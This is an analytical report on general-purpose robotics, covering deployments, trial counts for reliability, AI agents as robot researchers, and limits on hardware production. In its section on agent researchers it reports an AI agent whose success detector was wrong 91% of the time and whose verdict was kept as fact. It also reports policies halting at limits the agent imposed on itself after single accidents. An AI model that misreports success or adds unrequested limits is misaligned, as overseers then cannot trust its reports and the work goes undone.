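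Figure has since withdrawn most of the older robots. Fox reports that the company had them jump by themselves into a furnace of molten steel in Finland, which it said protected its designs and avoided having to take each robot apart. Figure had already replaced the model, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about how well the robots did their job.

NVIDIA, which supplies Skild's simulation software, says Skild reached $100 million in annual revenue, projected from recent sales, ten months after its first commercial deployment. That is the fastest commercial growth claimed for any of the five companies. NVIDIA also says Skild has more than 60 deployment partnerships, but these include inspection and security, where a robot mostly has to move around and look at things, so the revenue is not a measure of skilled handling.

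Companies publish human intervention rates less often than success rates, and sometimes publish only the change in the rate. Weave Robotics, which folds laundry for businesses around San Francisco with a Physical Intelligence policy, reported that adding its own recordings to the pre-training cut human interventions by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%, according to MoveTheNeedle.news's *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Without the starting rate, a 50% cut could mean a drop from ten interventions per load to five, or from one a day to one every two days. Another Physical Intelligence partner, Ultra, released a recording of a robot packing customers' orders for a full shift, with people stepping in when it got stuck. Ultra uses those interventions as further training data, so even an unreliable robot can be of some use.

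### Robots in homes

Home robots already sell well, but the popular ones do a single job. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers together make up a market of about $10 billion. Rivière and Denain estimate that a machine able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would create a large consumer market even if priced at about $20,000. Speed would matter less than in a factory, because the owner can go out while the robot works.

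No system in the 2026 announcements meets that standard. Helix 2.5 scored 56% on three chores while Figure's staff supervised. Rivière and Denain put the price of a Figure 03 at $130,000. The company 1X offers its Neo humanoid for $20,000, or $500 a month, but its demonstration of watering plants did not appear to be autonomous. Sunday, another home-robot company, was still testing an early version in February. It had shown its robot handling cutlery, a task many others avoid, but at no more than a quarter of human speed.

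Homes are also harder for robots than the tests suggest. Physical Intelligence's robots have tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but Rivière and Denain point out that a new home may be easier for a robot than a familiar dishwasher that is nearly full, or a plate with dried-on food.

Dream Labs bets that home use will begin with cheap and fairly useless robots. Businesses compare robots with workers on cost, speed and reliability, but a consumer may buy a robot because it is charming. Hugging Face sold more than 10,000 of its $399 Microduck, which waddles and roller-skates, within four days of its launch in August. Dream Labs expects such robots to become useful gradually, as data from those in homes improves later ones. This could work, but a robot like the Microduck collects very little data relevant to chores such as folding shirts.

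### What a jump would look like in the field

So far, deployments show no jump in what general-purpose robots do for paying customers. Most of the work is single, repetitive jobs in places arranged to suit the robot, and the largest humanoid deployment described above has 40 machines. Robots have improved faster at making a decent first attempt at a new task. Within a year, companies went from collecting many hours of robot data for each task to an hour, a few minutes or a single video. Robots succeeded less often with less teaching, and one that is right 60% of the time is of little use to a customer, but companies can now find out with much less data whether a robot might suit a new job.

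The clearest sign of a jump would be customer figures showing a collapse in rescues across many different jobs at once, say from several an hour to one or two a week. Another would be a robot that learns a client's second and third jobs in days, without engineers rearranging the site. Figure's own test would also be good evidence if an outside group ran it in 30 new homes, with chores Figure had not trained for, and the robot still finished nine in ten. Growth in the number of robots would be weaker evidence, since a company can install thousands of machines that all do the same narrow job.

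Results from robots at work also take time to reflect improvements. Figure's first humanoids spent 11 months at BMW before the 40 newer ones arrived, and most of the policies described here are less than eight months old. Robot skill could easily have risen sharply since the summer without the rise showing up in any customer's figures until well into 2027.

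## How physical trials limit the pace of research

Customers' figures lag behind robot skill partly because they come from robots working in real time, and researchers' measurements lag for the same reason. A programmer can test a change to a coding agent on thousands of problems at once by renting more processors, but a roboticist who changes a policy has to wait for an arm to do the chore, put everything back, and start again. If AI can't shorten that cycle, robotics may advance slowly even with many very good AI researchers.

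### Why a trial on a robot is slow

A physical trial of a two-minute chore takes two minutes, however many processors the laboratory has. Simulated trials can run faster than real time, which is how ETH Zurich and Nvidia taught simulated robots to walk in under four minutes.

After each physical trial, a person or the robot has to restore the scene. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that teach robots new tasks. It paired every physical task with a second one that undid it, such as taking a banana back out of a bowl. The robot had to learn both tasks, and spent part of its practice undoing its own work.

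Hardware also wears out and breaks. In the SEAR experiments, practice wore through the gripper pads. Zhang and colleagues damaged equipment in their hardware tests of GPT-6 Astra, and kept 33 real trials, compared with 2,100 in simulation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, some of Astra's real attempts took 20 minutes. At that rate, 2,100 real trials would occupy one robot day and night for 29 days.

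Real trials are also noisier. Friction changes as surfaces wear, and two robots of the same model behave slightly differently, so a good program can fail a trial by chance. Big training runs also leave little room for mistakes because data collection has long lead times. *Interesting Directions in Vision-Language-Action Model Research*, a post on the itcanthink blog, attributes the slower pace of innovation in flagship robot models to these lead times.

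### How many trials an answer takes

Suppose a laboratory has a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and a new version that succeeds 95% of the time. To find out which is better, it needs enough trials that chance is unlikely to hide or fake the difference. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual estimate for each policy is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 90% and 95%:

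n ≈ 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot policy is at least 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 straight successes. A policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n attempts without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 attempts.

| Question | Trials per policy | Robot time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
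| Is it 60% or 20%? | 20 | 40 minutes |
| Is it 95% or 90%? | 430 | 14 hours |
| Is it 99% or 98%? | 2,300 | 77 hours |
| Is it at least 99.9%? | 3,000, with no failures | 100 hours |

A policy that is exactly 99.9% reliable would pass the last test only one time in 20. A policy would need to be 99.99% reliable to have about a three-in-four chance of passing.

Most robot studies run far fewer trials than this. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLab* that ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time. Partial credit helps, because scoring a trial that ends with the plate halfway into the rack as partly successful gives more information than scoring it as a failure.

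A jump in success rate from 20% to 60% would take under an hour of robot time to detect, so the number of trials needed does little to slow early progress. It slows progress at the end, when a company is trying to raise a policy's success rate from 98% to 99% and each candidate improvement takes a few days to test.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

A policy trained only on human recordings can at best match the people who made them. Reinforcement learning on real robots can surpass them and avoids the sim-to-real gap, but it takes up robot time. QT-Opt, a Google system from 2018, learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real attempts, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field. Even at five seconds per attempt, that is about 800 hours of robot time.

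Newer methods need much less practice because they start from a VLA that can already do part of the job. The best-known is Recap, from Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, first trained a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done, treating failure as a very long wait. They then used it to judge each stretch of an attempt:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

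Suppose the network predicts that a task will take 1,000 more steps. If it predicts 900 more after 50 steps, the advantage is +50, so the robot is about a second ahead of schedule at 50 commands a second. If it instead predicts 980, the advantage is −30. The researchers label movements with an advantage above a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative". The vision-language-action model (VLA) trains on all of them with their labels, so failed attempts are useful too. The researchers then ask it only for positive movements. People still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and experts sometimes took over the controls to show the robot how to recover.

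Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. A robot that works faster speeds up research too, because it gets through more attempts in a day.

Physical Intelligence's next method, *RL Token* (2026), targeted the parts of a task that need the most precision. The VLA compresses its sensory input into a short list of numbers, and a much smaller network learns from that list while the large model stays fixed. The tasks included driving screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in cables. Physical Intelligence reports that minutes to hours of practice made the most precise stages up to three times faster, and that on those stages the robot could work faster than it did with a person steering it.

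Resets also slow physical trials. The method in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) mostly avoids them by letting the robot continue from whatever state the last attempt left behind. A vision-language model chooses from a list of tasks, favouring those that are possible in the current scene and that the robot has recently been failing. In one run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, about one every 47 seconds, and a person had to fix the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes. Across eight tasks, success rose from 55% to 71.9%. That is a decent improvement for a few hours of practice, but still far below the reliability needed for paid work.

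### Testing with less robot time

A simulator is the cheapest substitute for a robot. RoboLab simulates 120 tabletop tasks, and Yang and colleagues test only policies trained on real recordings, so that a policy cannot score well by memorising the simulator. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of trials. A simulator also lets researchers change one thing at a time. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under every change of lighting, but only 60% of the time when the wrist camera moved.

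Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab, which tests policies in simulation, with RoboArena, which rates them on real robots, and the two ranked the policies in the same order. But only four policies had both scores, and four policies would line up by chance one time in 24. The gaps between them were also wide, with the best policy at 28% and the worst at 3.4%. The comparison therefore supports using RoboLab to tell a good policy from a bad one, but gives little evidence that it can tell 90% from 95%. RoboLab also leaves out cloth and cables and has few tasks that depend on precise force, where simulators are least trustworthy.

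A *learned world model* is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will see after a given movement. Researchers can run a policy against these predictions instead of on a robot, without having to program the physics of a towel. The evidence that this works for testing is indirect. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a world model's feedback improved from 43.4% to 75.1% on four real tasks, compared with 61.4% for π0.5, so the feedback must have tracked reality to some extent. Testing is more demanding than training, though, because a world model that has mostly seen successful grasps may predict success for a grip that would really slip, and so consistently overrate the policy being tested.

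Laboratories can also buy more robots. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, built eight identical two-armed stations and put a coding agent in charge of each. The agents tried different ideas in parallel and copied what worked from one another through shared code. In one task, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. Going from one station to eight cut the time to solve Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to solve a task of inserting pins into four-millimetre holes from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

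Using eight times as many robots therefore made the work a little over twice as fast. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's work and less of it running robots, and their computing use grew faster than the number of robots. If some of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among the robots, the Push-T figures imply that the sequential part takes roughly an hour and a half, though this is only a rough estimate from two data points. Plain testing divides much better, and a hundred robots could run the 3,000-trial reliability test in an hour.

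### AI agents as robot researchers

Robot time is scarce, so it matters whether AI agents doing research can learn more from each hour of it. Several groups tested this in 2026. Where simulation works well, agents can already do research without a robot. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), for instance, a coding agent ran training experiments for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation.

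Manipulation is harder. Xiao and colleagues' agents first wrote their own software to reset the scene and judge success, using human feedback and a few minutes of example recordings, and then worked alone. When they could only write rules for the robot to follow, all three agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. When they could also train neural networks, agents reached 99% on Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie.

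The 99% success rate counts a trial as a success if any of the robot's eight tries worked. Eight independent tries with a 44% chance of success each would also give 99%. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure because a useful robot should recover from its mistakes. That is fair, but the measure differs from the success rates used elsewhere in the field. Meeting their target of 50 successful pin insertions in a row shows only that the policy is at least 94% reliable, with 95% confidence.

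The most striking result is from Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, who needed about ten minutes of robot time per task. Their agent built a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph and a description, then invented tasks for itself, found its weaknesses and improved its code. Only then did it touch the robot, for five trials. After each one it:

1. replayed the attempt in simulation and corrected the simulator until the replay matched what had happened;
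2. wrote several possible fixes;
3. tried them all in simulation and chose one for the next real trial.

The resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials of stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The best rival method succeeded in three, given the same five practice trials. The approach worked even though the simulator modeled the towel crudely, so an agent seems able to work with a roughly accurate simulator if it can occasionally check against the real world. However, Hu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and methods designed for hours of robot practice were bound to do poorly with only five trials. A person also reset the scene for each trial.

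Wang and colleagues let agents practise on real robots for up to 12 hours per task. Six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row. When a person then set up ten new scenes for each of the six resulting policies, only one policy succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had been resetting the scenes themselves during practice and had rarely produced hard ones. For example, Claude Opus 5 had to turn a T-shaped block by more than 90 degrees in 10 of its 64 practice starts, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

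An agent's mistakes can also persist. In one simulation run, Opus wrote a success detector whose reports of success were wrong 91% of the time. It saved the verdict as a fact and carried it into every later session. In 87 of the 116 real-robot tests that failed or partly failed, the policy stopped at a limit the agent had imposed on itself, often after a single accident in practice.

| Work | Robot time per task | In simulation | On real robots |
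|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Push-T with written rules | About 5 hours with one robot | All three agents solved it | One of three solved it |
| Hu and colleagues, barcode scanning | About 10 minutes | 85% | 8 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 on practised tasks | Up to 12 hours | 88% | 36%, counting half marks for partial success |

Push-T is the only task that appears in both columns, so the table can't show exactly how much is lost in moving to hardware. It does suggest that the loss depends heavily on how an agent uses the robot. Hu and colleagues' agent went back to the simulator after every real trial and lost little.

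Better general-purpose models should help here too. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, without changing the method, raised Hu and colleagues' simulated barcode score from 67% to 82%. Among the agents that wrote their programs in advance, Claude Fable 5.1 did best on Wang and colleagues' real robots, averaging 70%. It also taught a robot hand with 22 joints to type on a number pad at about five keys a second within two and a half hours, without a simulator.

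Some improvements in robot performance make testing slower. Astra scored 88% on Wang and colleagues' physical tasks when it watched the cameras and chose each move itself, compared with 41% when it wrote a program beforehand. But a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8. At 12.8 minutes each, 430 trials would take about 92 hours.

On this evidence, AI researchers can already remove much of the robot time needed to find a policy that mostly works, but they have not removed the time needed to show that it nearly always works. The best score in Hu and colleagues' real-world tests was ten successes out of ten, which is consistent with a policy that fails one time in four.

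How much physical trials slow an industry depends on how many robots it has. Testing 1,000 chores to the 99.9% standard, at 3,000 two-minute trials each, takes 100,000 robot-hours, which is over 11 years for one robot and about four days for a thousand. If a person spent a minute on every reset, the resets would take 25 people a full year, so the robots would have to do most of them themselves. Trials will slow a laboratory with eight arms far more than a manufacturer with thousands of machines, although the manufacturer would have to repeat some of the tests with every new version of the policy.

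## Hardware supply and how fast robots could be built

If a company finished an AI tomorrow that could control robots well enough to do most manual work, it would soon run out of robots to run it on. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly factories could make more. It assumes that money would be no obstacle and that ordinary engineers and managers, not superintelligent AI, would run the expansion.

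### Current output

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. If output kept doubling every six months until 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year, more than Denain and Rivière expect even after a huge surge in demand. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, since companies buy these for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell basic four-legged models for about $1,600.

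Robot arms are an old and slow-growing business. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published after the Epoch AI report, puts 2025 installations at just over 600,000 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. At that rate, annual installations would double in about nine years.

Humanoid robot shipments have kept growing quickly in 2026. The market researcher Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of the year and another 16,000 in the third quarter, the latter according to Prime's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The rise from the first half's quarterly average to the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months, so growth may already be slowing.

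Other counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide (TechNode, 2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Two Chinese industry bodies claimed more from China alone. One put the figure at over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) and the other at over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The counters may define humanoids differently, but they all agree that output is rising steeply.

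Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

### What a surge in demand does to production

Robots that could replace most manual workers would create enormous demand. Denain and Rivière looked for past cases in which a shock forced factories to make far more of a complex product. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock, where 1.25 means growth of 25% a year.

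| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

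They took 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber and drones, and multiplied each robot type's current yearly factor by it. Output of arms doubles every 98 months, a yearly factor of 1.09. After a shock:

1.09 × 1.4 = 1.52 a year, or a doubling every 20 months

1.09 × 2.2 = 2.40 a year, or a doubling every 9 to 10 months

For humanoids, they assumed that the doubling time would lengthen to about nine months (a yearly factor of 2.52) by the end of 2027, with output then at roughly 200,000 a year. The third quarter of 2026 already ran at 64,000 a year, so output would get there even if it doubled only every ten months. A shock at the end of 2027 and three years of faster growth give:

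200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The multiplication is the weak point of the estimate, because a product that already grows fast has less room to speed up. American tanks are the only case in the table where output was more than doubling every year before the shock. If humanoids then grew as fast as tanks did, by a factor of 4.47 a year, output would reach about 18 million, in the middle of the range.

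Wartime production could overstate how fast robots could be built, because governments could order car makers to build tanks and nobody is likely to do that for household robots. It could also understate it, because a machine that replaces a worker for a fraction of the wage would be worth more to its maker than any of these products. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimated in January 2025 that a $10,000 humanoid working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour in hardware.

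Todd also reached a much higher production figure by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories switched to 80-kilogram robots and half the capacity carried over:

90 million × 1,500 ÷ 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd thought this might take under five years. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter supported the figure by pointing out that combat aircraft output rose tenfold in one to two years early in the Second World War. Tenfold growth every year would take production from 10,000 to a billion in five years, but Todd replied that even the wartime factories had not sustained that rate. His estimate fails on the supply of parts. Other readers objected that a robot has far more joints and motors than a car, and that factories usually stop because they run out of parts.

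### Reducers and other parts

An electric motor small enough to fit in a robot's joint spins fast but with little turning force. A *reducer* is a compact set of precise gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for turning force. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor spinning at 3,000 turns a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute, with up to 100 times the force, minus losses to friction. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and Denain and Rivière think reducers would run out first.

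The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and about 2 million of the cycloidal type common in elbows. The humanoid in their parts list uses six of the first and four of the second:

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The third type, the strain wave reducer, is small enough for wrists and fingers. At 12 million a year, it would allow a million humanoids. Ceilings for other parts are higher:

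| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. VerWey gives 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours for a typical humanoid battery, so building a billion robots a year would use one to two times the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries the world makes now. A suggestion Todd passed on, that this would take ten times the world's lithium output, therefore looks too pessimistic. But a billion robots a year would need 2,000 times the current output of planetary reducers.

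These ceilings assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, but the 600,000 arms installed in 2025 have six or seven motors each, so they probably took around 4 million reducers of various types. The parts list may also miss a bottleneck. VerWey cites financial analysts who thought that only certain torque sensors, touch sensors and planetary roller screws were still hard to mass-produce. Reducers could still be in short supply if manufacturers know how to mass-produce them but have had no reason to make enough.

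That would also make the shortage fairly easy to fix. Unlike chipmakers, the manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres and need no clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding and accepting lower margins than the Japanese firms that led the market. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock. They think a shock could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

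### Factories

Building a factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine if money is no object. Tesla took eight months in Shanghai to go from breaking ground to trial production of cars. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker there. Ford refitted one in Louisville for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

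To estimate how much factory space humanoids need, Denain and Rivière used RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant belonging to the American company Agility. Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. They assumed it would manage 60% of that:

6,000 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot a year

10 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

The 110 million square feet of factory space equals about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building it would take an estimated 40,000 construction workers, and running the lines would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. The estimate for running the lines looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at that ratio of workers to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000, although larger plants should need fewer people per robot.

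In early 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, and use the space for its Optimus humanoid. On 21 October the company reported that production had started, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The conversion took about nine months, in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate.

Reaching full output is taking longer. The line is designed to make a million robots a year, and Tesla has not disclosed its output. In September the company was building several hundred a week, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Even 500 a week would be 26,000 a year, less than 3% of capacity. Musk said the goal of 20,000 a week was at least a year away, because Optimus has about 10,000 parts and the scarcest one limits production. So the lead time of six to nine months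 covers only the wait for a line's first robot, and the line may need another year or more to get near full speed.

### A surge at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combined these limits to estimate how many robots factories could be making by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. The figures are in millions of robots a year.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | Only if nearly everything goes right |
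|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | Above 15 |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 | 8–15 | 20 |
| Drones | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding parts supply, leaving about two years of rapid production. Drone production can grow sooner. Ukrainian makers started in workshops, without conventional factories, and reached over 2 million drones a year.

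Projections that assume no surge are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000. A sudden leap in skill would therefore multiply 2030 output by 3 to 20. But ten million robots working 20 hours a day at human speed would do the work of 25 million people on eight-hour shifts. Billions of people do physical work, so a year's production at that rate would add roughly 1% to the world's physical labour.

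A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gave a slower estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots. This is closer to Denain and Rivière than it sounds. If humanoid output reached 2 million in 2030 and then grew 30% a year, a pace Todd thinks many large companies have sustained, the total built would pass 100 million in 2040, 13 years after the surge began. If output reached 10 million in 2030 and grew at the same rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2035. These calculations don't subtract robots that wear out.

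### Hands

The 500,000 ceiling is based on the parts list for a fairly cheap humanoid without very dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's latest hand has roughly 50 actuators, the motor units that move the joints. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, gives 25 per hand in *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hands Revealed*, which would make 50 for the pair.

The difference matters for supply. The strain wave ceiling of a million robots implies 12 of these reducers per robot. If every finger actuator needed one too, 25 per hand would raise that to 62:

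12 million ÷ 62 ≈ 190,000 humanoids a year

With 50 per hand, the ceiling would fall to about 110,000. Both ceilings are below the output Denain and Rivière expect by the end of 2027 even without a surge. Finger reducers are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing suppliers may lack the capacity to make them in bulk.

Tesla has had trouble with Optimus's hands for more than a year. The trade paper DIGITIMES reported that Tesla paused orders for Optimus parts in mid-2025 because joint motors overheated, transmission parts wore out quickly and batteries were weak. That October, problems with the hands stopped assembly and left Tesla with a stock of partly built robots (TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025)). Lambert relayed a report in September 2026 that the hands were still breaking and that suppliers could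 not keep up. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that a month later Musk moved customer deliveries to late 2027, citing hands, durability and AI, and that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems. These mechanical failures are separate from the missing sense of touch that Rodney Brooks stresses, since a hand with perfect sensors could still strip its gears.

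Replacing worn-out hands would take up production capacity as well as money. If a pair lasted six months, a robot that worked for three years would need six pairs, or 300 finger actuators at 25 per hand. The six-month lifetime is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable figure for such a hand in continuous work. One of Todd's readers made a similar point about whole robots, noting that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and need roughly 22 times the usual maintenance.

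Robots can do plenty of work without fingers. Denain and Rivière expect the first big demand to come from logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, and they point to the precise work Physical Intelligence has done with simple grippers. A software advance that worked well with grippers could therefore spread several times faster than one that needed human-like hands.

### Other bodies, and arms already in use

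Humanoids may turn out to be the wrong robots to count when estimating supply. VerWey notes that the best form for AI-controlled robots may not exist yet, and AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls it cartoonish to picture humanoids simply taking workers' places in factories. A robot with a wheeled base and two arms needs no thigh joints, so using that design would largely remove the limit on planetary reducers. But suppliers for a new design would start from nothing, in an industry that already has few standard parts.

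Industrial arms avoid that problem. Denain and Rivière left arms out of their 2030 scenario, but their method extends to them easily. If factories were installing about 700,000 arms a year by the end of 2027, in line with the federation's forecast, three years of post-shock growth would raise annual installations to between 2.5 and 10 million. Installing 10 million would take 60 to 70 million reducers, about four times current world production of all three types, so arms would run into the same shortage as humanoids.

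Robot arms already in factories need no new reducers. The International Federation of Robotics counts 5 million industrial robots in use, as many as the low end of the plausible range for humanoid production in 2030. Owners could in principle install new software on the existing robots within months. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test on UR5e arms is weak evidence that a policy can transfer to industrial hardware.

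Most of these arms sense little beyond the angles of their own joints, so their owners would have to add cameras, along with a better gripper and a computer able to run the policy. Cameras are cheap and abundant, so this is a much smaller job than building a robot. But the arms are bolted to the floor and most already have work to do, so a better policy would add less labour than 5 million new robots. It would let a welding arm do other tasks between welds, or let a small workshop use an arm without hiring a programmer.

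### Robots that build robots

Tesla and Figure both plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Taken far enough, this would become an industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks during such an explosion.

Using robots to build robots would probably have little effect in the first years, because workers are not what limits production. If factories made 200,000 humanoids in 2028 and used them all to build more, the robots would do the work of 500,000 people on eight-hour shifts, assuming they worked 20 hours a day at human speed. That is several times the workforce that Denain and Rivière think would be needed to make 10 million robots a year. Manufacturers could hire that many people anyway. Todd made the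 same point in the discussion of his essay, adding that robots would matter more once companies struggled to find enough workers.

Robot labour would help sooner if it went into making reducers and the machine tools that cut them, or into building factories through the night. Better management could help too. Todd guessed that superintelligent AI might make the expansion two to ten times faster than history suggests, and a commenter on the essay guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year, but neither explained how enough reducers could be made in time.

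## Growth models of a sudden robotics advance

For the first few years after a jump in robot skill, the number of robots would depend largely on the supply of parts and factories. Growth models mostly cover the period after that, when there are enough robots to do much of the work of building more. The usual assumption in these models is that AI can already control machines as well as a person can, so the estimates are relevant to the effects of a jump but hardly at all to its likelihood.

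### Why factories would speed up after software

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that physical production will take off later than AI research, and more slowly at first. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves far more records to learn from, and happens entirely on computers. Its technology also improves faster. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company that trains a better AI model can also run millions of copies immediately, whereas a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build its first million.

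The first of their three stages, in which AI directs human workers, needs no better robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would correct their technique, reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (office workers moving to manual jobs) = 12, or about 10

The factor of three for firms looks too high. It comes from comparing average firms with the top few percent, and some of the difference reflects better equipment, which advice can't supply. Damon Binder's 2026 technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread in productivity comes from management, research, computing and education, the things AI could plausibly improve.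 That suggests a factor nearer 1.2 than 3, which would cut the total gain from twelvefold to about fivefold.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Once robots can replace manual workers, growth depends on how quickly the stock of robots doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

For the first estimate, they compared what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. They put US manufacturing in 2022 at $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of capital, which must be a slip for trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a table of official US data, gives $2,668 billion of value added for that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reposts government figures, gives $5,464 billion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. The slip does not affect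 the ratio:

5,464 ÷ 2,668 ≈ 2.05 years

(The essay's summary table also prints both doubling-time formulas upside down, so that they give growth rates instead of times.)

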